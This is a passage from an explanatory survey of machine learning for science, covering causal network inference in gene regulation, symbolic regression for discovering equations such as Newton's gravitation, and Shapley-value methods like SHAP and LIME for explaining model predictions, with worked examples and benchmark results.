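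Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested methods on both real cells and simulated cells with a known network. The simplest method, Mean Difference, ranks causal links by how much the average activity of one gene changes when an experimenter turns down another. It had done well in an earlier CausalBench contest. Each method received a score from 0 to 1 based on the share of its predicted links that were right and the share of true links it found, with more weight on the first. With 10 genes and no measurement noise, AVICI (a pretrained neural network) scored 0.92, DCDI (a continuous optimisation method) scored 0.90, and Mean Difference scored 0.80. With 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, Mean Difference did best.

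Mean Difference also tended to score highest on real melanoma cells. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the scores measured how strongly genes respond to interventions, which is almost what the method calculates. The disagreement between the methods is more informative, because it does not depend on any measure of which network is correct. With all 221 genes included, the two most similar networks had only 4.8% of their combined arrows in common, so at most one of them can be largely right.

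Gaps in the experiments may explain part of the poor performance. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) used a model to predict the results of interventions that nobody had carried out and added these predictions to the data. Leading methods from the CausalBench contest then missed significantly fewer real effects.

### Which assumption failed?

Defenders of causal methods reply that real cells violate many assumptions at once, so one cannot tell from a poor score on real data what went wrong. In *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) simulated cells with 25 genes and introduced seven problems one at a time, including feedback loops, hidden common causes, mixtures of cell types and dropout, in which the measurement records an active gene as zero. Their main experiment tested six methods on each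 problem at five levels, with ten repetitions, for a total of 2,100 runs. A repeat with nonlinear effects and an experiment that combined three of the problems brought the total to 6,120.

The table shows how well the methods found links in the main experiment, both ignoring direction and taking it into account. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, which are higher when a method ranks true links above false ones, up to a perfect score of 1.

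| Method | Links, clean data | Links, 80% dropout | Directed arrows, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| GES | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| PC | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Correlation | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The causal methods clearly outperformed correlation on clean data. With heavy dropout, they did about as well as correlation, and the gap between correlation and NOTEARS was smaller than the margin of error. When dropout occurred together with other problems, correlation did best on sparse networks with heavy dropout, and GES did best on dense ones.

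Hidden common causes lowered every method's score to between 0.59 and 0.70. On dense networks, NOTEARS scored 0.95 and GES, the next best, scored 0.72. NOTEARS cannot represent feedback loops but still scored 0.92 on networks that had them, perhaps because the simulated feedback was weak.

These results partly support the defenders, because they show that specific faults in the data can erase a real advantage. In Sprengel and Velten's tests, AVICI and DCDI also lost their lead once measurement noise was added. But Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues gave every gene the same noise variance, one of the conditions under which variances reveal direction, and their version of GES orders genes by variance. The near-perfect scores for directed arrows may therefore be partly due to the variance clue that Reisach and colleagues found.

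The reply also offers limited help to a biologist with real data. Biologists can detect dropout from an excess of zeros, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues recommend using correlation in that case or filling in the missing values first. They recommend interventions wherever a hidden common cause is likely, because it leaves no such sign and no method can separate its effects from direct causation using observational data alone.

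### Rankings that change with the test

Some newer methods, such as AVICI, use a neural network trained on many simulated systems with known graphs. The trained network then outputs a graph for any new table of data. Such a method may do well on a benchmark because its training data included similar systems.

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 artificial systems. A program generated 1,000 of these at random. Another 100 imitate everyday processes, such as how wildfire smoke affects people's behaviour and breathing, and the last 100 are built around scientific equations. The table shows average F1 scores without interventions. F1 combines the share of predicted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and a perfect score is 1.

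| Method | Random systems | Everyday processes | Scientific equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM (pretrained) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Regression in a random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

NOTEARS did no better on this measure than a control that puts the variables in a random order and runs regressions. But the control predicts many more false arrows, and NOTEARS had far fewer wrong and missing arrows in total. GIES, which dates from 2012, matched or beat most of the pretrained methods.

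The order changed again on 13 real tables with published graphs, including the T-cell data. CDFM came first with 0.39, and TabCausal, from the same team as the benchmark, came second with 0.34. FoundCause, the leader on all three artificial families, fell to 0.21. The exact order on real data means little, because scores varied widely between tables and the published graphs, which come from experts or experiments, may be wrong. Still, a method's lead on the 1,200 artificial systems did not predict its rank on the real ones.

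Li and colleagues checked whether the pretrained methods' scores depended on having trained on similar data. They compared each method's results on the kinds of graph, effect and noise that its developers had documented in its training with its results on other kinds. FoundCause scored about 60% higher than four conventional search methods on both groups. TabCausal's lead shrank slightly on the undocumented kinds, and AVICI's relative score fell the most. Overlap with the training data therefore had little effect on the ranking, at least where developers had documented it. All the undocumented kinds came from the benchmark's own generator, so the check cannot explain why FoundCause did so badly on real tables. Li and colleagues have held back half of the systems for future tests, because later models could train on anything they publish.

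More data alone would not solve the problem. On systems with 30 variables, most of the improvement came between 100 and 1,000 rows, and scores levelled off after about 2,000. FoundCause's score rose only from 0.64 with 1,000 rows to 0.66 with 10,000.

### Findings that experiments confirmed

The effect of Erk on Akt remains a clear case of a learned network correctly predicting the result of an experiment. The experiment confirmed the link in T cells, though biologists had already seen it in cancer cells.

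*Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* (2017) reports that causal networks differed between biological settings, so blocking the same protein could have different effects. Its experiments measured signalling proteins over time in different settings and with different inhibitors, and independent validation experiments supported the finding. This also affects how researchers should test their methods, because a reference network that biologists have pieced together from many kinds of cells may be wrong for the cells in a particular dataset. A method could then be penalised for identifying a causal link that is correct in those cells.

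Recent gene networks have recovered some known biology. In the melanoma data, most of Sprengel and Velten's methods correctly placed a group of immune genes downstream of the gene STAT1, but many of the other links the methods predicted around STAT1 had little support in the literature. Sprengel and Velten advise biologists to treat the predicted links with caution, because it is still hard to say how likely any one of them is to be real.

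## Discovering equations from measurements

A causal graph records which variables affect which, while an equation also gives the size and shape of each effect. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues tried to recover Newton's law of gravitation from the movements of bodies in the solar system. Because this law is already known, they could check their method's answer before anyone used the method to look for unknown laws.

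They took positions and velocities from NASA's HORIZONS system for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in total. The data ran from 1980 to 2013 in half-hour steps, and they kept the last three years for testing. HORIZONS calculates these figures from a model of gravity that astronomers have fitted to their measurements, although the paper treats them as observations. The data are therefore much cleaner than raw sightings and already follow the law that the method had to find.

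### From orbits to a formula

In the first of two stages, Lemos and colleagues trained a graph network, a neural network that treats the bodies as points and the possible forces between them as links. For each of the 465 pairs, the network takes the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number per body, and it outputs a force. The program then calculates each body's acceleration by dividing the total force on it by its number, which therefore plays the role of mass. Training adjusts the network and the 31 numbers until these accelerations match the data.

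The learned masses were off by about 9.1% on average, and the simulated orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months. The second stage was symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits data. Lemos and colleagues applied it to 500 examples of the network's inputs and outputs, using a program called PySR. Of more than 100 million formulas that the program tested, the one with the best score was

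F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

Here M₁ and M₂ are the masses, **r** is the displacement, r is its length, and G is a constant. Since **r** has length r, the force falls with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law. When the researchers replaced the network with this formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. Even before this refitting, the formula predicted orbits better than the network it approximated, probably because it was too simple to reproduce the network's small errors.

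Some masses remained uncertain because a body's mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Its mass cancels out when we calculate its own acceleration. Mercury and Venus have no moons, so their masses are hard to estimate.

Lemos and colleagues say that the rediscovery was possible only because of assumptions like the ones they built in. They included Newton's second law, by dividing force by mass, and the third law, by making the forces within each pair equal and opposite. They gave the network only relative positions, so its predictions could not depend on where the solar system is. They also rotated the data randomly during training to teach the network to ignore orientation, and entered distances as logarithms to make forces of very different sizes easier to learn. They still had to find how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them.

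### How symbolic regression works

PySR is an open-source counterpart to Eureqa, the commercial program that fitted formulas to the airline and solar series. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes how it represents each formula as a tree. The variables and constants are the leaves, and operations such as multiplication join them. Written for one direction in space, the law of gravitation is

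C × M₁ × M₂ × x ÷ (r × r × r)

This tree has seven leaves and six operations. PySR measures complexity by counting both, which gives 13. Users can change the measure, because a function that is ordinary in particle physics may be very strange in fluid dynamics.

The search imitates evolution. By default, the program creates 40 separate populations of 1,000 small random formulas. It repeatedly draws a few formulas from a population, usually picks the most accurate, and changes a copy of it. A mutation might replace r with r × r. A crossover swaps parts between two formulas, so that M₁ × M₂ from one can join x ÷ (r × r × r) from another. The new formula replaces the oldest member of the population rather than the worst, which keeps the formulas from becoming too similar too early.

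The program occasionally simplifies the formulas and adjusts their constants with a standard optimiser. It does not simplify after every change, because a useless formula can be a step towards a good one. For example, x × x − x × x equals zero, but one more mutation can turn it into x × x − x × y. Good formulas also migrate between populations.

Throughout the search, the program keeps the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. These formulas make up a trade-off curve called the Pareto frontier. According to *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025), a formula belongs on it if no other formula is both simpler and more accurate. To choose among them, Lemos and colleagues scored each formula by how much accuracy it gained over the next simpler one per unit of added complexity. One formula with complexity 17 gained nothing over one with complexity 13 because both predicted the same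 orbits.

The curve is rarely that clear, and a person usually has to choose the formula. In *Discovering Equations for the Thermodynamics of South Asian Monsoon Precipitation* (2026), researchers ran each search from three random starting points. They chose formulas that predicted well and made physical sense, and preferred those that turned up in more than one run. A formula that appears only once is more likely to be an accident of the search.

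### Sparse regression and a damped spring

In SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in 2016, the user writes down a library of terms that might appear in the equation, and the program looks for a combination that uses only a few of them. This avoids searching through expression trees.

Suppose a weight on a spring has position x and velocity v, and its true acceleration is −4x − 0.5v. The first term comes from the spring's pull and the second from friction. We measure the acceleration four times, each time with an error of 0.1.

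| Position x | Velocity v | True acceleration | Measured acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4.5 | −4.4 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| −1 | −1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

Let the library contain a constant, x, v and the product xv. Ordinary regression with all four terms gives

acceleration = 0.05 − 4.05x − 0.45v + 0.05xv

This matches every measurement exactly, including the errors. SINDy then removes the terms whose coefficients are below a threshold, say 0.1, in absolute value and fits the rest again. This leaves −4.05x − 0.45v, which has the right form and is close to the true equation. With real data, the remaining coefficients usually change at each refit, and SINDy repeats the two steps until it removes no more terms.

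This is much faster than an evolutionary search, but it can find only terms that are in the library. The library above, for example, has no term for friction that grows with the cube of the velocity. Adding every plausible term soon becomes impractical. A library of all products of up to three factors, including the constant, has 10 terms for two variables and 286 for ten. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) recommends using physical assumptions, such as symmetry, to keep the library small.

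### Fitting the data and finding the formula

For years, researchers tested these methods on textbook equations, mainly a set of 100 from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. A later test suite called SRSD gave the variables more realistic ranges. Such tests became unreliable once researchers began using language models in the search, because a model can identify a known equation from the variable names and reproduce it from memory.

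In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used two methods to make it harder for language models to recite known equations. For 111 problems, they rearranged a Feynman equation so that one of its inputs became the quantity to predict, and they discarded any problem that a language model could solve without data. The other 128 problems, called LSR-Synth, combine familiar terms with invented ones. For a chemical reaction, the usual term −kA might appear beside kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. Two experts checked that the resulting equations were plausible.

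The benchmark measures separately whether a formula fits the data and whether it has the right form. The best system found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the invented ones, the best scores ranged from 10% in physics to 28% in materials science.

Fit has since improved greatly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, had a language model write numerical tools after each failure, then trained a smaller model to use them. The system fitted 79.1% of the LSR-Synth problems to within 1% at every test point, and 71.3% to within 0.1%. However, it had developed its tools on the same problems, and running the tools in a fixed order without a language model scored 77.5%. The system solved 63.8% of the SRSD problems, which were not used to develop the tools, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier method.

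A formula can fit well over a limited range and still be wrong. Between 0 and 1, for example, x − x³/6 stays within 1% of sin x, but at x = 3 it is −1.5, while sin x is 0.14. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) shows how much this matters. Yao, Yin and colleagues built a fixed library of powers, exponentials, logarithms and similar terms without using the meaning of any variable, and added terms one at a time. They also tried terms that a language model proposed after reading the scientific context. In the table, a formula counts as fitting if more than 95% of its test predictions are within 1%.

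| Method | Fits the data | Has the right form |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| SR-Scientist (a language model that writes and runs analysis code) | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| Language model's terms only | 49.8% | 8.1% |
| Fixed library | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Fixed library and language model's terms | 77.3% | 18.8% |

Roughly three-quarters of the fixed library's good fits had the wrong form. Adding the language model's terms to the full library did not improve results, but when Yao and colleagues cut the library down to powers and products, adding those terms raised the share of good fits from 27.5% to 58.1%. A language model's scientific knowledge therefore helps when the library has gaps, but this benchmark's equations consist mostly of standard parts. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026), a newer system found the right form for at most 12.7% of the same problems. The two studies judged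 correctness by somewhat different rules, so the gap between that figure and Yao and colleagues' 19.8% means little.

Current models do better when they can choose their own experiments. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on 118 problems built from published research. In one part, they altered published laws, hid them in a simulator and let each model choose which inputs to try. OpenAI's GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of cases, while the average across all the models was about 12%.

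Another part used real scientific data, with no hidden answer, and scored each formula on how well it fit the data and whether it obeyed known scientific constraints. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one also obeyed the constraints better only 53.6% of the time (counting ties as half), barely better than chance. One model's best-fitting formula in nuclear physics contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

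### New equations

The strongest example of a new equation that scientists have since used comes from oceanography. Ocean models divide the sea into cells too large to show mesoscale eddies, the swirling currents that affect the wider circulation, so modellers need a formula that estimates their effect from what the model does calculate. *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) describes how Zanna and Bolton found one in 2020 by sparse regression on 1,000 snapshots from a simulation. Researchers then put the formula into ocean circulation models and ran them for long periods. Such use by specialists is weaker evidence than general acceptance would be, and the formula is an approximation for coarse models rather than a law of nature.

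Researchers have found other new formulas in similar ways. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023) presents a short equation for cloud cover that satisfies physical principles and outperformed other methods on new data informed by observations. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes a formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. Researchers found it with the same combination of graph network and symbolic regression used for the law of gravitation. Like the eddy formula, both formulas came from detailed simulations, which supply far more complete data than instruments do.

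In March 2026, physicists working with an AI agent used exact calculations to find a general formula for how strongly waves on deep water interact, covering one class of interactions with any number of waves. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga, 2026) later tested whether machines could find the formula without guidance from physicists. The problem is hard because a different polynomial applies in each region of wave frequencies. Symbolic regression failed, with and without a language model. Single agents found the whole formula in only 4 of 18 attempts. In most of the others, they found a correct piece but could not extend it.

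Zhou and colleagues then gave the problem to two teams, each with a lead agent that checked the work of two others. Both teams found the formula. The same arrangement produced a new expression for a harder case with six waves. The expression passed 140 exact tests in 58 regions but has not been proved. The agents could check every guess against an exact value at any frequencies they chose, which a scientist with a fixed set of noisy measurements cannot do.

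### Does a short equation explain anything?

Many researchers treat a short equation as interpretable because it is short. *Introduction to Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025) calls discovered equations human-interpretable in principle and says they let scientists understand mechanisms and check models against theory. Cranmer argues that the equation that gives the most insight is often one that balances accuracy with simplicity. Kepler's short rule linking the size of a planet's orbit to the time the planet takes to complete it later helped Newton discover gravitation.

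Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, object that calling an equation interpretable because it is sparse, meaning compact and made of familiar parts, confuses sparsity with understanding. All 16 papers on equation discovery that they reviewed treated sparsity as a sign of interpretability, and only two also considered the mechanism behind the equation. They propose that a model is interpretable only if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills a known role in a model derived from those principles.

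They test the two views on the formula

u = aF − bF²

In the equation u = aF − bF², if F is the force on the end of a beam and u is how far the end moves, an engineer can recognise aF as the ordinary elastic response and −bF² as a correction for the beam getting stiffer as it bends. The same equation could describe a student's test score relative to the average, u, after F hours of revision. With a = 4 and b = 0.2, the score peaks at 20 points above average after 10 hours and returns to the average after 20 hours.

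The formula is as interpretable as before by the sparsity standard, since anyone can calculate the peak, but it doesn't explain the decline. Long hours might exhaust students, or the students who struggle most might revise the longest. A student deciding whether to revise for an eleventh hour needs to know which explanation is right, and the formula is the same in both cases. It explains the model's predictions but not the students, which is how Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditing a model from learning about the world.

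Rowan and Doostan are right that a short equation is not necessarily interpretable, but their definition has awkward consequences. Under it, a neural network with thousands of weights is interpretable if it represents the energy stored in a stretched material, because physicists know what that energy is. Kepler's laws were not interpretable until Newton derived them about 70 years later. Basic principles can never be interpretable, because there is nothing deeper to derive them from. Rowan and Doostan accept this, and conclude that revolutionary discoveries are not interpretable when scientists make them.

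They also concede that a short equation is useful even before anyone understands it, because someone may later derive it from known principles, as Newton did with Kepler's laws. Anyone is unlikely to do the same with the weights of a large neural network. Lemos and colleagues take a similar view of their own method and advise scientists to treat its formulas as a shortlist for further experiments.

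## Shapley values: dividing a prediction among its inputs

Many of the models that predict best on data in tables add up the outputs of thousands of decision trees, too many for a person to follow. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) took a model with 2,000 trees that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They explained individual predictions using feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the prediction. When they compared the explanations for many people, they found that marital status had the most influence. They suspected that many of the recorded incomes were the joint incomes of couples.

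The year after this paper won its award at the Barcelona workshop, Lundberg and Lee renamed the method SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations", in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). That paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025.

### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the members and the prediction as the earnings. Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, and we can find its average prediction when only some of them are known.

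| Known inputs | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| A only | 20 |
| B only | 16 |
| Both | 30 |

The two inputs together raise the prediction from 10 to 30, so there are 20 points to divide. If we reveal A first, A adds 10 and B then adds another 10. If we reveal B first, B adds 6 and A then adds 14. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over the possible orders, so A gets (10 + 14) / 2 = 12 and B gets (6 + 10) / 2 = 8.

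With n inputs, the value of input i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value function v(S) is the model's prediction given only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is how much the prediction changes when i is added. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, both shares are one half.

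The formula is the only one that meets the four conditions, or axioms, listed in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). Efficiency requires the values to add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Symmetry requires equal values for two inputs that always contribute equally. Uninformativeness requires a value of zero for an input that never changes the prediction. Additivity requires an input's value for the sum of two models to equal the sum of its values for each model.

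In the example, A alone adds 10 points and B alone adds 6, but together they add 20. Neither can produce the extra 4 points without the other, so by symmetry Shapley's formula gives each of them 2. This seems a fair way to share credit, but it gives no further information about how the model combines A and B.

Lundberg and Lee replaced some of these axioms with a condition called consistency. It requires that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are known, that input's value must not fall. They relied on a 1985 proof by the economist Peyton Young that only Shapley values satisfy such conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes the value function v as given. Defining v differently gives different values, which uniquely satisfy the same conditions for that v.

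### LIME and the other methods that SHAP unified

Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods explain a prediction with the same kind of sum:

g(z) = φ0 + φ1z1 + φ2z2 + … + φMzM

Here M is the number of inputs, each z is 1 if its input is present and 0 if it is missing, and φ0 is the prediction with every input missing. Three of the six methods already used Shapley's formula. Two others, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit for a neural network's output back through its layers to the inputs.

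The sixth is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had introduced in 2016. To explain why a model classified an email as spam, LIME makes many copies of the email with different words deleted and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The regression coefficients are the explanation. For images, LIME blanks out patches instead of deleting words.

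LIME's inventors chose the weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values. A copy with k of the M inputs present gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the sum to match the model exactly when no inputs or all inputs are present. In the two-input example, the coefficients must therefore add up to 20, while the single-input rows pull them towards 10 and 6 with equal weight. The best compromise adds 2 to each, giving 12 and 8 again.

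The choice of weights matters in practice. When Lundberg and Lee explained a decision tree with ten inputs, LIME's usual weights reversed the direction of some effects.

They also compared the methods with human judgement. In one test, 30 people learned about a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither, and were asked to divide a score of 2 between the symptoms. Shapley's formula gives each symptom +1, the average of the 5 it adds when counted first and the 3 it takes away when counted second. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. The test shows that SHAP divides credit as people do, but not that people draw correct conclusions from the result.

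### What it means for an input to be "not known"

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the predictions. Drawing these values independently of the known inputs gives interventional Shapley values, while drawing them only from cases that match the known inputs gives conditional Shapley values.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with two yes-or-no inputs that always agree. Suppose the inputs record whether people smoke and whether they buy cigarettes, and half the people do both while half do neither. The model outputs 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, and it ignores purchases. The table breaks down the model's prediction for a smoker.

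| Known inputs | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smoking only | 1 | 1 |
| Purchases only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Value for smoking** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Value for purchases** | **0** | **0.25** |

The two columns differ in the third row. If we know only that someone buys cigarettes, conditional replacement fills in that the person smokes, so the expected prediction rises to 1. Purchases then get half the credit although the model never uses them. Independent replacement avoids this by running the model on people who buy cigarettes but don't smoke. The data contain no such people, so the model's output for them may be meaningless.

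Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement and used independent replacement as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent replacement is the correct choice, because an explanation should describe what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both choices. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing and notes that conditional values require estimating how the inputs depend on each other, which is difficult.

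Chen and colleagues describe interventional Shapley values as true to the model and conditional ones as true to the data, and they tested both on two tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the conditional one. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to genes that the model did not use.

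Conditional values can also expose indirect bias. If a bank removes a sensitive input from its model but keeps inputs correlated with it, the sensitive input still receives credit.

But being true to the data in this sense does not solve the suppressor problem in Haufe and colleagues' example, where the model recovers Y by adding X2 to X1 = Y − X2. Suppose that Y and X2 are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance, and that in one case Y = 7 and X2 = 3. Interventional values give X2 a credit of 3. Conditional values give it 2.5, because X2 helps predict Y only once X1 is known. A reader could not tell from either value that X2 is irrelevant to Y.

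### Computing the values

An exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of the inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion. The classic shortcut samples some of the possible orders and averages what each input adds. Kernel SHAP instead samples subsets and fits the weighted regression, which estimates all the values at once. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, it needed fewer runs of the model than sampling orders did to reach the same accuracy. Both methods work with any model, but repeating either one gives slightly different answers.

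Shapley values can be calculated exactly for some models. In a linear model with independent replacement, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its difference from its average. In a model that adds up one curve per input, it is the curve's height at that input minus the curve's average height, so SHAP adds little to graphs of the curves.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents an exact algorithm for trees that avoids listing the subsets. A tree's prediction depends only on the inputs along the path to a leaf, so the algorithm can work through the leaves. When it reaches a split on an unknown input, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Its running time is proportional to the number of cases, trees and leaves, and to the square of the trees' depth. For data on 10,745 visits by kidney patients,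 general-purpose sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time. Measuring the interactions between pairs of inputs as well would have taken more than three years.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) made the calculation faster still. It treats each of the other inputs as available to the model with probability p. In the two-input example, A adds 10(1 − p) + 14p = 10 + 4p on average, and averaging this over all p from 0 to 1 gives A's Shapley value, 12. For trees, eight values of p are enough to calculate the result to the limit of the computer's precision. The method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the older algorithm on ordinary processors, and XGBoost, a popular program for building trees, has adopted it.

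Wettenstein and colleagues note that this way of filling in unknown inputs can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions, because the weights depend on how each tree arranges its splits. They say most people use it anyway because it is fast.

Neural networks have no comparable shortcut, so users generally rely on estimates. *Verified SHAP* (2026) offers provable bounds on a network's exact Shapley values, which would at least let users see how far off an estimate could be.

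### Reading attributions as predictions about change

Reducing an input that has a positive Shapley value can raise the output, although people may expect the opposite. In the sickness score example, a patient with both symptoms has a score of 2 and the fever has a Shapley value of +1, but curing the fever would raise the score to 5.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem covers every method whose values add up to the difference from the average prediction and which treats a sum of single-input curves one curve at a time. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. Suppose a user looks at an attribution and guesses whether the model's output rises or falls as one input increases slightly. The theorem says that

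specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model. A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both.

The proof is easiest to follow with a single input, where the Shapley value is this person's prediction minus the average prediction. We can leave the model unchanged for everyone similar to this person and raise or lower its predictions for everyone else. This changes the average, so it can produce any Shapley value, whether the model's curve near this person is rising, falling or flat. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same method works with many inputs if the model is flexible enough to bend in a few places, as neural networks are but linear models are not.

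A worst case might never occur in practice, so they also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to guess whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. They checked the guesses by changing each input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods based on the model's slope at the point being explained did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

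These results are consistent with the loan test by Chen and colleagues, in which interventional values worked well. That test used a linear model for the log-odds and moved each input to its average, which is the comparison the values measure. Bilodeau and colleagues studied small changes to the inputs of flexible models. They recommend finding out how a prediction responds to a change by making the change and running the model. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs, catching more than 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms, as long as the output cannot change faster than the inputs.

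### Reading attributions as importance

Another group of critics objects to treating the values as a ranking of importance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an input can get a value of zero even though it matters to the prediction, while an input that doesn't matter gets a larger one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two inputs:

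| First input | Second input | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

When both inputs are 1, the first input alone determines the prediction, which would be 1 whatever the second input was. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average prediction is 0.75. Knowing only the first input raises it to 1, and knowing only the second raises it to 1.25. The first input therefore adds 0.25 when it is revealed first and subtracts 0.25 when it is revealed second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. The second input's Shapley value is 0.25.

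Létoffé and colleagues regard this as a flaw in SHAP and want scientists to reassess their most significant SHAP-based conclusions. The arithmetic is right, so a value of zero can't be taken to mean that an input did not matter. It is less clear that SHAP fails to measure what it is meant to measure, because the second input does raise the expected prediction for someone who doesn't yet know the first. Létoffé and colleagues define relevance by which inputs are enough to guarantee the prediction, and that can't be determined from an average.

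Their corrected version keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. It sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the same prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, the first input then gets 1 and the second gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from their program, nuSHAP, with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top three inputs. They conclude that the two sets of rankings are essentially unrelated, but the average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset on iris flowers.

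The corrected values also have limitations. They reflect only whether the prediction changes, not by how much, so for a numerical prediction the user must decide how large a difference counts as a change. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated. For example, Chang and colleagues' two additive models were about equally accurate but gave opposite impressions of the effect of race. If a developer switches from one model to the other, a ranking that is faithful to each has to change, and one that stays the same must be wrong about one of them unless it is incomplete and doesn't rank race against the inputs that overlap with it.

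### When methods disagree

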